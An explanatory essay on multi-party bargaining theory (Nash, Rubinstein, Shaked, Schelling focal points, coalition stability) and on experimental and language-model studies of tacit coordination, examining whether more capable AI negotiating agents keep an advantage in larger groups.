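# Focal points and coalition formation among AI agents in bargaining with more than two parties

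## What changes when more than two parties bargain

In bargaining, parties who could all gain from an agreement settle on which one to make. People and firms now delegate some of this to language-model agents, which are large language models that send messages, make offers and vote on a party's behalf. When two agents bargain over a price, there is no deal unless both accept. When there are more than two, some may form a coalition, a subset that agrees on a joint course of action, possibly at the others' expense. The agents also need a way to settle on the same agreement, since many agreements would be acceptable to enough of them. They may use a focal point, an option that people or agents converge on because it stands out and each expects the others to notice it.

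In the abstract of the Princeton senior thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), Joie Zhang reports preliminary negotiation experiments with more than two agents. Zhang takes the results to suggest that more capable models can keep, and sometimes increase, their advantage in these larger groups through focal points and coalitions.

Testing that claim requires theory much older than language models. It also requires defining "stronger" and "advantage", because both words have more than one reasonable meaning.

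### Surplus, fallback payoffs and the Nash solution

Suppose two parties, A and B, can share 100 points if they agree on how to divide them. If they don't agree, A gets 20 points from elsewhere and B gets nothing. These amounts are their fallback payoffs. The surplus is what the parties together gain by agreeing, which here is 100 minus 20, or 80 points.

Any division that gives A more than 20 and B more than 0 is better for both than no deal, so many divisions are acceptable. Nash's rule, from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), selects the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallback payoffs. If A receives x points, the product is (x − 20)(100 − x). An even split gives 30 × 50 = 1,500, and so does a 70–30 split. The product is highest when A gets 60 and B gets 40, at 40 × 40 = 1,600. Each party then gets its fallback payoff plus half the surplus. Whenever the parties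 divide something that each values in proportion to the amount, such as money, the rule gives them equal gains.

Nash derived the product rule from four conditions that a sensible agreement should meet, and showed that no other rule meets them all. No available alternative may be better for both parties. If the parties would pick an agreement from a large set of options, they should still pick it when some of the other options are removed. In a symmetrical situation, they should gain equally. The units used to measure each party's satisfaction should not affect the agreement.

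To prove this, we choose units so that the agreement with the largest product of gains gives each party a gain of 1. Lotteries between agreements count as agreements, so no agreement can have gains that sum to more than 2. If one did, a lottery with a small chance of that agreement and otherwise (1, 1) would have a product above 1. All possible agreements therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one side along the line where the gains sum to 2. Symmetry and efficiency select (1, 1) in that square, and the condition about smaller sets then makes it the choice in the original problem as well.

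When parties trade objects and have no money to even things out, their gains may be unequal. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine items, and the best trade gives Bill a gain of 12 and Jack a gain of 5. The theory attaches no meaning to comparing one person's units with another's, so these numbers don't show that Bill out-negotiated Jack. The possibility of unequal gains matters for experiments that use items instead of money. Zhang uses the Nash solution as the standard of fairness in two of the three games in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*. One of the two is a game of dividing items, where a fair outcome need not be an equal one.

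### Adding a third party

Suppose three parties, A, B and C, divide 100 points, with fallback payoffs of zero. The Nash formula extends easily to this case. It maximises the product of all three gains, which gives each party 33⅓ points. Whether this equal split is a good prediction depends on who has to consent.

Under unanimity, all three parties must accept a division, so each has a veto. A pair that breaks away gets nothing, so no side deal is worth making. Under majority rule, two of the three votes pass a division, so two parties can settle without the third. *Coalitional Games* (Narahari, 2012), a set of lecture notes, illustrates what follows with an example of 300 units, scaled here to 100 points. A and B first agree on 50 each, which leaves C with nothing. C then offers B 75 and keeps 25. That leaves A with nothing, so A offers C about 62 and keeps about 38.

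No division of the points is stable. The party with the most points has at least a third of the 100, so the other two have at most 66⅔ between them and could vote to split all 100 between themselves. In game theory, this means that the core, the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on for all its members, is empty.

The Nash formula captures none of this. Its inputs are the possible divisions and the fallback payoffs, which are the same under both voting rules, so it gives each party 33⅓ under either rule. Narahari, drawing on the game theorist Roger Myerson, explains that the formula is relevant only if the full group is the one coalition that can negotiate effectively. Under majority rule, the formula can still be right on average, since each party averages 33⅓ over many rounds if each pair is equally likely to form and splits evenly. But it may be far off in predicting any single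 agreement.

The failure is plainer under an intermediate rule, where a division passes if A and one other party accept it. The Nash formula still gives A only a third, even though only A is indispensable. B and C can undercut each other to become A's partner, and the only division in the core gives A all 100 points. Real bargainers might not push things that far, and Narahari lists milder outcomes, such as 40–30–30 and 50–25–25, as equally conceivable.

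Timing also matters in a way it could not with two parties. The pair that settles early has the advantage if coalition agreements are binding, but if they are tentative, coalitions that negotiate late have the advantage because they can overturn earlier agreements. The number of possible coalitions also grows quickly with the number of parties. Two parties can form one coalition of two or more members, three can form four, five can form 26, and ten can form 1,013.

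*Nash Bargaining in Coalitional Games* (Vohra and Ray, 2025) keeps the Nash solution's product of gains over individual fallback payoffs, but maximises it only over divisions that no coalition can block by leaving and giving each of its members more. A party's own fallback and a coalition's threat affect this solution differently. If A, B and C must all agree to divide 100 points, and each has a fallback payoff of 0, each gets 33⅓. Raising A's fallback to 20 raises A's share to 46⅔ and lowers B's and C's to 26⅔ each. If A's fallback is instead 0 but A and B can earn 60 together by leaving, the split stays equal, because it already gives the two of them 66⅔. If they can earn 80 together, the solution becomes 40 for A, 40 for B and 20 for C.

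Under majority rule, every pair can threaten to take all 100 points, so no division is stable. Vohra and Ray avoid this problem by requiring a breakaway coalition to divide its takings by the same Nash rule that governs the whole group. If A and B have 50 each, C can no longer tempt B with 75, because a coalition of B and C would also have to split the points evenly. The requirement leaves exactly three outcomes, in each of which two parties get 50 and one gets nothing. The theory doesn't determine which party gets nothing, so that depends on other factors, such as focal points, the right to propose, and perhaps skill.

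### Two meanings of "stronger"

When people call a negotiator strong, they can mean that the negotiator is skilled, reading the others well and arguing persuasively. They can also mean that the negotiator is in a good position, with a veto, a better fallback payoff, or more chances to make the offer, which bring what economists call proposal power. In the three-party examples above, the parties were equally skilled, and every advantage came from position.

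Nash deliberately assumed that bargainers are "equal in bargaining skill", and he expressed this in the condition that symmetrical situations produce equal gains. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, describe this as a break with tradition. Economists had long held that the outcome must depend on a vague "bargaining ability", and even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, left it to psychology. Binmore and colleagues follow Nash and set aside how to bargain more skilfully. In their main model two parties, A and B, take turns making offers, and the division depends on how patient each is. When offers follow one another quickly, A's share is B's discount rate divided by the sum of both rates. If B's discount rate is twice A's, A gets two thirds, regardless of how skilled either of them is.

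Zhang's claim concerns the other meaning, a capability gap, which is the difference in general ability between the models in a negotiation. Zhang measures it by LMArena Elo, a public rating based on people's votes between pairs of model answers. The theory can show the value of a veto but doesn't directly predict how much a model gains from 100 extra rating points. A theorem about proposers or fallback payoffs is evidence about better models only if the better model also gets the better position.

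Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) also gives reason to doubt that ability reliably helps. If "bargaining skill" just means whatever winners have, it goes with success by definition. If it means intelligence or skill in debate, Schelling thought it was not always an advantage and was sometimes a handicap. A sophisticated negotiator, for example, may find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. He also describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but makes an enforceable bet with an outsider to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Once the seller knows of the bet, the buyer has more bargaining power because he can no longer profitably pay more than $16,000.

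Evidence from two-party bargaining supports treating a language model's general ability, its bargaining skill and the division of the surplus as separate matters. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that practised negotiating and was rewarded according to the economic result. It extracted more than twice the surplus that much larger general-purpose models did, including GPT-5.4. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more capable models realised more of the possible surplus, with baseline models reaching 91.0%, mid-tier models 96.4% and flagship models 98.9%, but how it was divided depended on patience and on which company had made the model.

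Other evidence does link capability to how the surplus is divided. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, a conference paper with the same title as the thesis, Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that more capable models raised joint efficiency and also extracted more from weaker ones. More capable models may therefore plausibly have an advantage in dividing the surplus, at least in some games. Testing whether that advantage persists in larger groups requires a way to measure it.

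### Measuring an advantage

In a hypothetical case with fallback payoffs of zero, a strong agent gets 60 of 100 points against one opponent. Against four opponents, it gets 30 and they get 17.5 each. Four simple measures give four different results for how its advantage changed. One measure, the equal-share multiple, is a party's share of the total multiplied by the number of parties, so 1 means an equal share.

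| Measure | One opponent | Four opponents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw share of the 100 points | 60 | 30 | Halves |
| Equal-share multiple | 1.2 | 1.5 | Rises |
| Points above an equal share | 10 | 10 | None |
| Lead over the average opponent, in points | 20 | 12.5 | Falls |

The raw share is the easiest measure to dismiss, since it would fall as parties were added even if all the agents were identical. Choosing among the other measures is harder. The highest possible equal-share multiple rises with the number of parties, since an agent that takes everything scores 2 in a pair and 5 in a group of five. The lead over the average opponent corrects for this. With n parties and a multiple of m, the lead equals 100 × (m − 1)/(n − 1), which is the agent's excess over an equal share as a percentage of the largest possible excess.

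In a group of five, the strong agent needs 24 points to keep its share at 1.2 times the equal share, and 36 points to keep its lead over each other agent at 20. If it gets between 24 and 36 points, one researcher could truthfully report that its advantage grew and another that it shrank. Comparing its share with the Nash solution leads to the same problem, because with these fallback payoffs the Nash share is the equal share, and the strong agent's excess over it is unchanged as a difference but larger as a ratio.

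The result also depends on the fallback payoffs. If the strong agent had started the two-party game with a fallback of 20 against its opponent's 0, as A did earlier, 60 points would be exactly its Nash share, and skill would explain none of it. A cleaner test is to replace the strong agent with a weaker model, keep the fallback, voting rule and speaking turn the same, and measure how many points the party loses. This also detects any change in the total, which a measure based on shares hides.

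Majority rule also makes average scores harder to interpret, because an agent can raise its average by joining more winning coalitions as well as by getting better terms. In three-party games over 100 points, a strong agent might join the winning pair nine times out of ten and always split evenly with its partner. It would average 45 points, an equal-share multiple of 1.35, without ever getting better terms than its partner. Another agent could average the same 45 under unanimity by persuading both opponents to accept less than an equal share in every game. Telling the two apart requires a record of who was in each coalition and what each member got.

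## How focal points select one agreement among many

When every party must consent, Nash's formula gives a single division, but it leaves out the bargaining process. A model that includes each offer in turn predicts a single division for two patient parties but allows any division for three, so something outside the model must determine which division the three agree on. Schelling thought that they settle on an agreement that stands out.

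### One division with two parties, any division with three

In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, A and B take turns making offers, with no final round. A point received one round later is worth only δ points now, where the discount factor δ is between 0 and 1, and close to 1 for a patient party. Rubinstein looked for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of plans from which no party could gain by departing at any stage, even after something unexpected. This rules out empty threats, which a party would not want to carry out if the moment came.

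Rubinstein proved that the two-party game has only one such equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues give a short proof by Avner Shaked and John Sutton, which is simplest when both parties have the same δ. Let M be the largest fraction of the total that a proposer gets in any equilibrium, and m the smallest. The responder proposes next and can get at most M then, so it accepts anything above δM now. The proposer can therefore keep at least 1 − δM. The responder will also get at least m if it waits, so it rejects anything below δm, and the proposer can keep at most 1 − δm. Subtracting the lower limit from the upper shows that M − m is at most δ(M − m). Since δ is below 1, M and m must be equal, and the proposer's share is 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, A gets 52.6 points out of 100 and B gets 47.4. The split is closer to even when the parties are more patient.

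Shaked showed that this result fails with a third party. In his example, A, B and C take turns proposing a division, which takes effect only if both of the others accept it. Otherwise, the next party proposes one round later. If δ is at least 1/2, every division is the immediate outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Suppose everyone expects a division that gives A and B 10 points each and C 80, although A makes the first proposal. A proposes this division and the others accept. In this equilibrium, if a proposer asks for more than its expected share, everyone's expectations change. If A instead asks for 40 and offers B and C 30 each, everyone now expects all 100 points to go to one of the parties that A offered less than 50, say B. B rejects the 30, because 100 points in the next round are worth at least 50 now. B then proposes to take everything, and A and C accept, since a rejection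 would only lead to another proposal that gives B everything. A would therefore have done better to propose the expected division and get 10 points instead of nothing.

The same threat also enforces the punishment. If the parties had expected C to get everything, B, as the next proposer, would have had to offer C all 100 points. If B had tried to keep some of them, expectations would have shifted again because B was now the party asking for too much, and B would still have got nothing.

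The construction requires enough patience for one party to reject the proposal. A proposer who keeps anything leaves less than 100 points for the other two, so at least one of them is offered less than 50 and will reject it for 100 points a round later if δ is at least 1/2. With five parties, at least one of the other four is offered less than 25, so a δ of 1/4 is enough. In general, δ must be at least 1/(n − 1) for n parties. Adding parties therefore lowers the patience needed to sustain any given division. The construction fails with two parties because δ would have to be 1, meaning that delay does not reduce the value of the points. Okbay (2012), in *One–Memory in Multiperson Bargaining*, states the general result that with more than two players and enough patience, every feasible division is possible in equilibrium.

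Theorists can recover a single answer by assuming that parties ignore the history of the bargaining and always behave the same way in the same position. Three parties then divide the total in the proportions 1 : δ : δ², in the order they propose. With a δ of 0.9, they get 36.9, 33.2 and 29.9 points. But ignoring history is a strong assumption about what people believe. Binmore and colleagues point out that, in the two-party game, it means B keeps expecting A to offer an even split even if A has demanded 60% every time so far.

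Even the two-party result depends on how finely the money can be divided. If a dollar can be divided only into whole cents, and δ is above 0.99, any division can again be an equilibrium. Binmore and colleagues doubt that this often matters in practice, because people rarely judge the cost of delay that finely. I think it matters more for software agents, which may lose nothing by waiting.

### Schelling's answer

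Every equilibrium in Shaked's example depends on a shared expectation about the division, but the model doesn't explain how the parties come to share it. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling looked for the explanation in details that game theorists usually leave out, such as names, precedents and landmarks.

The review *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) discusses an example from Schelling in which two army commanders want to stop their advance without fighting each other but can't communicate. Many lines across the map would be acceptable to both, but a river stands out, and each can expect the other to notice it. Stopping there may leave one army with less territory, but its commander accepts this because there is no other line at which both expect to stop.

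Schelling also tested the idea informally on people he knew. When two people had to name the same side of a coin, 36 out of 42 chose heads. Another test was closer to bargaining among several parties. Three people, labelled A, B and C, each wrote down the three letters in some order. If all three lists matched, the person whose letter came first would get $3, the second $2 and the third $1. Otherwise nobody would get anything. Nine of the 12 people labelled A wrote ABC, as did 10 of the 12 labelled B and 14 of the 16 labelled C. The people labelled C chose alphabetical order most often, even though it would give them the least, but the samples were tiny and the prizes were hypothetical.

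Schelling expected the same cues to matter when the parties can talk, partly because of deadlines. If the bargaining has a fixed end, each party must eventually decide what to accept without hearing from the others again, which puts them in the commanders' position. If they know which agreement will stand out at that point, they can anticipate it earlier.

He also argued that a party making a concession needs an obvious place to stop. A negotiator who has demanded 60% and comes down to 50% can plausibly refuse to go further. If the negotiator comes down to 49% instead, the other side has no reason to think that 49% is the limit and will wait for more. This argument applies even without a deadline. A party concedes until it expects the other side to believe that it will concede no more, and the other side can believe this most easily at a prominent point.

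### Why people converge

People might choose a prominent option because it is the first to occur to them, which Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden (1994) called primary salience. An option has secondary salience for someone who expects it to occur first to others. They also considered a third possibility, closer to Schelling's own idea, that people look for a rule that would lead everyone to the same option. In their experiment, people who had no reason to match anyone often named the year of their birth or their home town. Most people who were paid for giving the same answer as a stranger named 1990, the year of the experiment, and London, so they were evidently not just giving the first answer that came to mind.

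Economists have developed two main accounts of how people settle on a focal point. One is based on levels of reasoning. A level-0 player chooses naively, perhaps taking the option with the most striking label. Players at higher levels make the best reply to what they think the other player will probably do. A level-1 player assumes the other is level-0, a level-2 player assumes the other is level-1, and so on. If payoffs are equal and level-0 players take the option labelled X, players at every higher level take it too.

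The other account is team reasoning, which Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed. The players ask "What should we do?" and look for a combination of choices that is good for them as a group and that each can identify without talking. Each then does their part. Schelling explicitly rejected an explanation based on naive first choices and preferred one closer to team reasoning.

The two accounts usually predict the same choice, because an option that strikes one person first will often strike others too. *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a type of game in which their predictions differ. Two people choose among three unlabelled options and are paid only if they match. Matching on either of the first two pays each of them 10, and matching on the third pays 9. If naive players go for a 10, so do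 all the higher-level players, but they can't tell the two 10s apart, so they match half the time and average 5. A team reasoner chooses the 9 because it is the only option both players can single out, and two team reasoners get 9 every time. Experiments of this type suggest that most people can reason either way, and that small details of the game affect which way they do.

In bargaining, the difference between team reasoning and reasoning in levels matters most when an option stands out but favours one side. A team reasoner has a reason to accept the smaller share, since the group does better with any agreement than with none. Someone reasoning in levels may start by assuming the other person will go for the larger payoff, and may then ignore what makes the option stand out.

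### What happens when the parties want different agreements

Some focal points come from the payoffs themselves. An even split is the obvious example, but it is hard to tell whether people choose it because it stands out or because they think it is fair. Alvin Roth and several co-authors had two people bargain over 100 lottery tickets, each of which gave its holder a 1% chance of winning that person's own prize. The prizes differed in size, so the two people could have equal numbers of tickets or equal expected winnings, but not both. Nash's theory predicts 50 tickets each, because in that theory the size of a prize is only a matter of units.

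People commonly split the lottery tickets equally when each knew only their own prize. When both prizes were known, they often equalised their expected winnings instead. With prizes of $20 and $5, for instance, they would give 20 tickets to the person with the larger prize and 80 to the other, for expected winnings of $4 each. Roth and Keith Murnighan (1982) then varied who knew what. Agreements stayed close to 50 tickets each whenever the person with the smaller prize didn't know both prizes, and otherwise moved towards equal expected winnings. The same bargaining problem therefore had two focal points, and how much each influenced the agreement depended on who knew both prizes.

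To separate prominence from fairness, other researchers have used cues that should have no value in themselves. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, two people pooled their cards to make a set of four aces worth £10, and each privately demanded part of the money. If the demands totalled more than £10, they got nothing. Neither could make the set alone, so holding more aces gave no extra bargaining power. When both held two aces, 95% demanded £5. When one held three aces and the other held one, people noticed the cue, but those it favoured were reluctant to rely on it fully. Only about half of each group demanded £5. A third of those with one ace demanded £2.50, which matches their share of the aces, but only 12% of those with three aces demanded the corresponding £7.50, and twice as many demanded £6.

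Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found a much weaker effect in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). In one of their games, pairs of students in a class each chose X or Y without communicating, and were paid only if they matched. When either match paid both players $5, 76% chose X, enough for two random players to match 64% of the time. The researchers then made the payoffs unequal, so that X paid one player more and Y paid the other more. With payoffs of $5 and $5.10, only 52% chose X, and the expected matching rate fell to 38%. The rate was 46% with $5 and $6, and 47% with $5 and $10. All three rates are below the 50% expected if players chose by tossing coins.

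Selfishness doesn't fully explain this, because when the difference was only ten cents, the players whom X favoured were *less* likely to choose it. Reasoning in levels can produce this pattern. Suppose I think there is a 60% chance that the other player will choose their own favourite. If the payoffs are $5 and $5.10, giving way earns me $3.00 on average and insisting earns me $2.04, so I give way. If they are $5 and $10, giving way still earns $3.00 but insisting earns $4.00, so I insist. If both players reason this way, they both give way over ten cents and both insist over five dollars, so they fail to match in either case.

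Parravano and Poulsen (2015) tested whether higher stakes help players coordinate in similar games, with payoffs ranging from a tenth of the usual amount to three times as much. Higher stakes led more people to choose the labelled option when payoffs were equal, but did not change how often players matched when payoffs were unequal.

Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) got a more encouraging result in *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, using a game that looks more like bargaining. Two players see a grid on a screen, with one player's base on the left and the other's on the right. Discs with money values lie on the grid. Without communicating, each player claims whichever discs they want. If no disc is claimed twice, they keep what they claimed, and otherwise both get nothing. In some versions, one disc lies close to each base, while in others both discs are in the middle column,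 the same distance from both bases. The payoffs are identical across versions, so any difference in behaviour must come from the layout.

The results for two discs, given as the players' expected earnings as a percentage of the money available, were as follows.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each player | Both discs in the middle | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 and £5 | 84.4% | 46.7% | 37.7 |
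| £6 and £5 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 16.2 |
| £8 and £3 | 51.4% | 45.7% | 5.7 |
| £10 and £1 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 1.9 |

When the discs were worth £6 and £5, roughly three quarters of players claimed the one nearer to them, including players who were nearer to the £5 disc. The layout still helped significantly when the discs were worth £8 and £3, but not when they were worth £10 and £1.

Both sets of results show that a cue becomes less effective when it favours one side, but they differ in how quickly this happens. The way the choice is presented may explain the difference. Crawford and his co-authors showed players two complete divisions of the money, each labelled with an arbitrary letter. This draws attention to who gets more, and the letter X has no connection with either player. On the grid, players think about which discs to claim, and closeness links each disc to a particular person, much as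 people treat things near them as theirs. A player who follows the cue takes "my" disc and does not have to vote for a division that favours someone else. The experiments also differed in their participants and payoffs, so the comparison can't prove that presentation was responsible. But it suggests that a label works better in bargaining if each party can tell from it what belongs to them.

Two follow-up studies looked at what weakens the cues. In one, which Isoni, Sugden and Zheng cover in their 2020 review, both ways of matching gave the larger payoff to the same player, so the result was unequal either way and neither player could gain by holding out for the other match. People agreed more often in this game than when each preferred a different match, even with payoffs as far apart as 17 and 4. The main obstacle was conflict over which agreement to choose, rather than inequality itself.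 Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, tested whether people would follow cues more readily if they didn't know whether their interests conflicted, and found that they followed them less. Uncertainty about the payoffs seems to hinder coordination by itself.

In the 2025 paper, Isoni and colleagues also report a version of the grid game in which a disputed disc is lost but the players keep their other discs. Claiming every disc then never leaves a player worse off than claiming fewer, so someone who reasons only about their own best reply should claim them all. Across 24 games with 100 participants, between 35% and 63% did so, and more than half did so in only four games. Most of the others claimed one side of the most equal division available, and people were more likely to claim nearby discs than distant ones. Generosity might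 explain why people left some discs alone, but not why they tended to leave the distant ones. At least a large minority seem to have been trying to find a division that would work for both players.

In all of these experiments with labels, the players could not communicate. Schelling's claim about open bargaining has less support. In a 2014 experiment on the same kind of grid, players had 90 seconds to make and revise claims that both could see. They rarely left money unclaimed, and they divided it as equally as they could. Closeness influenced who got the larger share only when several divisions were equally good on both counts. This result is probably more relevant to language-model agents, which usually bargain by exchanging messages. Labels could still decide who gets the larger share, but only after the parties have looked for an efficient and roughly equal agreement.

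### More parties need a stronger cue

Nearly all of this evidence comes from pairs. A cue that works well enough for two people may fail in a larger group, even if each person responds to it as they would in a pair.

Suppose each party independently picks one of three options, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The chance that two parties match is 0.6² + 0.2² + 0.2², or 0.44. The chance that five parties all match is 0.6⁵ + 0.2⁵ + 0.2⁵, or about 0.08. The last column of the table shows the probability with which each party must pick the leading option for the whole group to match as often as the original pair, if the other two options remain equally likely.

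| Number of parties | Chance that all match | Probability needed for the leading option |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 23% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 8% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.92 |

Alphabetical order was an unusually strong cue in Schelling's game. Given the proportions he found, randomly chosen players in roles A, B and C would all write ABC about 55% of the time.

The match rate for pairs can also be a misleading guide to larger groups. If everyone chooses between just two options at random, a pair matches 50% of the time, more than the 44% in the example above. But all five parties in a group match only 6% of the time, less than the 8% in that example. A large group benefits more from having one clear favourite than from having few options. This matters when interpreting studies that score coordination by the chance that two randomly drawn choosers match, such as *Tacit Coordination of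 Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026).

The voting rule also matters. The chance that at least three of five parties pick the same option is about 80%, compared with 8% for all five, so a group that needs unanimity benefits much more from a strong focal point than one that can decide by majority. But under majority rule, the parties can also agree on who to leave out, which creates many more options to choose from.

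In a real negotiation, one party can make a proposal and the others then only have to decide whether to accept it, rather than all guessing at once. Russell Cooper and colleagues (1993) tested a simple form of this with pairs, in a game where the players could match their choices in two ways. One match paid the first player 600 points and the second 200, and the other did the reverse. With no communication, the pairs reached the first player's favourite outcome 19% of the time. This rose to 96% when the first player could send a non-binding message about what they intended to do. It rose to 62% when the first player merely moved first, even though the second player couldn't see the move, because being first was enough to make that player's preference stand out.

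It helps that only one person is speaking. The survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* reports that one-way messages work better than two-way messages in games like this one, where the players have to settle on one of several mirror-image outcomes. If all five members of a group announce different proposals, they may be no closer to agreement than before. Even a single proposal is less likely to succeed in a larger group if everyone has to accept it. If four parties each accept with a probability of 0.9, independently of one another, all four will accept only 66% of the time.

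### Who gains from a focal point

A focal point can help everyone reach an agreement and still favour one of them. One army gets more land only because of where the river runs, and A would have received three times as much as C under alphabetical order. Neither advantage requires better negotiating skill, a veto or a better fallback payoff.

A party that can influence which agreement stands out therefore has more bargaining power. In Shaked's game, patient parties can sustain any division they all expect, so a party that can influence those expectations can influence its own share. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, the person with a $20 prize would expect to win $10 if the two players split the tickets evenly, but only $4 if they equalised their expected winnings. That person gains if the other doesn't find out about the larger prize, or if they keep talking about tickets.

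When people can bargain openly, equality is itself a strong focal point, so a party that wants more than an equal share has to overcome it. Its chances are probably best when equality can be measured in several ways or when the items being divided don't split evenly. People also differ in the cues they respond to. In an experiment by Matthew Jackson and Yiqing Xing (2014), Indian participants were more likely than Americans to follow a prompt towards an unequal outcome, while Americans responded more strongly to a prompt towards an equal one. A party trying to steer a group therefore has to know what will stand out to the others.

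It is less clear whether skilled bargainers deliberately steer bargaining towards cues that favour them. Some players didn't take the larger share that the grid suggested for them, and in 2020 Isoni and colleagues still listed such attempts as a topic for future research.

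## Which options language models treat as focal

Which options stand out to a language-model agent depends on how its model was trained. Two agents running on the same model may therefore easily settle on the same option, while agents from different companies, or an agent and a person, may not.

Aharon and colleagues tested this on more than 20 models, using two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions from a 2010 study by Nicholas Bardsley and several co-authors. Bardsley's team had put the questions to around 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One Nottingham question offers Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. There were three instructions. Under "pick", people simply chose an option. Under "guess", they tried to name the option that a random partner would choose. Under "coordinate", both partners earned points only if they chose the same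 option. The models got the same questions but were told that their partner was another language model. Each question was run 90 times, 30 for each of three random orders of the options.

### Agreement without communication

The study uses the coordination index to measure agreement. The index is the chance that two randomly drawn choosers picked the same option. If n choosers answer a question and mⱼ of them pick option j, the index is the sum of mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) over all options, divided by n(n − 1). Suppose ten choosers split 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0 across five options. Then 6 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 32 of the 90 ordered pairs match, and the index is 0.36. The normalised index multiplies this by the number of options, which gives 1.78. With five options, the normalised index averages 1 if choosers pick at random and is 5 if they all pick the same option.

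The table shows the average normalised index for people and for two model families, Meta's Llama (three versions) and Alibaba's Qwen (two versions).

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
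| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models coordinate as well as people or better in almost every case, but they seem to do so differently. People's answers rarely matched when they were just asked to pick an option, and matched much more often when they were asked to coordinate. The models' answers were already similar when they were asked to pick, and the instruction to coordinate added little. Runs of the same model share tendencies, whereas people's tastes vary, so much of the models' score may come from this similarity rather than from predicting what a partner will choose.

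These scores for pairs can also be high despite disagreement that would matter in a larger group. An even split between two of five options scores 2.5, as high as any model score in the table, and the models mostly split between two answers on the question about times of the week.

Mixing model families lowers the score. If every Llama agent chose money and every Qwen agent chose chocolate, each family would score 5 on its own, but an equal mix would score only about 2.5. When Aharon and colleagues pooled seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham "guess" and "coordinate" questions. Agreement was substantially higher within a single family. Aharon and colleagues write that people still outperformed single families on those questions, but in their reported averages Llama scored higher than people on both, so the size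 of the human lead is unclear.

### Where models and people diverge

Three Nottingham questions produced the largest gaps between people and models. For the times of the week, people trying to match overwhelmingly chose Saturday night. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida, while the models tended to choose whichever was listed first. Among five prizes, people chose money and scored 4.33, while the models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71.

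Telling the models that they and their partner were from Nottingham fixed the problem with the question about times. They then chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74. This did not help with the question about places, so Aharon and colleagues instead told the models to choose the option most unlike the others. The models switched to Ontario, the only option outside the United States. Under the same instruction, their most common choice of prize became "win nothing". Both instructions raised agreement among the models, but only the one about Nottingham brought them closer to people's choices. Agents that agreed on Ontario, for example, could still fail to match a person who chose Florida.

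Mixing people's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B lowered the normalised index compared with people alone. Under "coordinate", it was 0.54 lower on the Amsterdam questions and 0.87 lower on the Nottingham ones. With the cultural instruction, the reductions were 0.09 and 0.49.

Aharon and colleagues also sorted the answers by what might make them stand out. An option could stand out by being unique, by being the only one without some property, or by being extreme or central. On the Nottingham questions, people used most of these cues, while GPT-oss-120B concentrated on central options. On the Amsterdam questions, the model's choices were spread more evenly, so its preference for central options is not a general rule. Another language model did the sorting, which involves some judgement. Some of the models' choices rested on properties that few people would notice. Given the years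 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000 when guessing, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

### More reasoning and more capable models

Aharon and colleagues varied how long the GPT-oss models reasoned before answering and found that longer reasoning brought no clear improvement and sometimes a decline. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate argument and then picked the first option in the list anyway. Two agents that both do this will match only 20% of the time if they see separately shuffled lists of five options, which is no better than chance, but they will always match if they see the same list. Agents in a negotiation usually see the same messages in the same order, so the habit could help them agree, but it could also favour whichever party spoke first. The study didn't test either effect.

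Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found a similar problem in a game where the safe choice was to avoid guessing. One player, Alice, sees either a cat or a dog, and the other, Bob, has to guess which. A right guess earns them 10 points together and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or off as a free signal, or pay 5 points to let Bob see the animal. If Bob guesses from the light, they can expect more than the 5 points guaranteed by paying only if he has a better than 75% chance of reading the signal correctly.

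The players could not agree on a code beforehand. Gemini 3 Pro used "light on" to mean a cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and in their written reasoning both justified the choice as the usual or natural one. Pairs of different models scored well below the safe 5 points. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was an identical copy. As Alice, it then gave up points to show the animal only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time it turned the light on for both animals, so Bob could not infer from the light which animal it was.

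In another of their games, the agents had to choose between a lever that paid slightly more and one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. So models may disagree about whether to follow labels or payoffs even when their interests are identical. In the game with the animals, a short shared instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led the agents to consistently take the safe 5 points.

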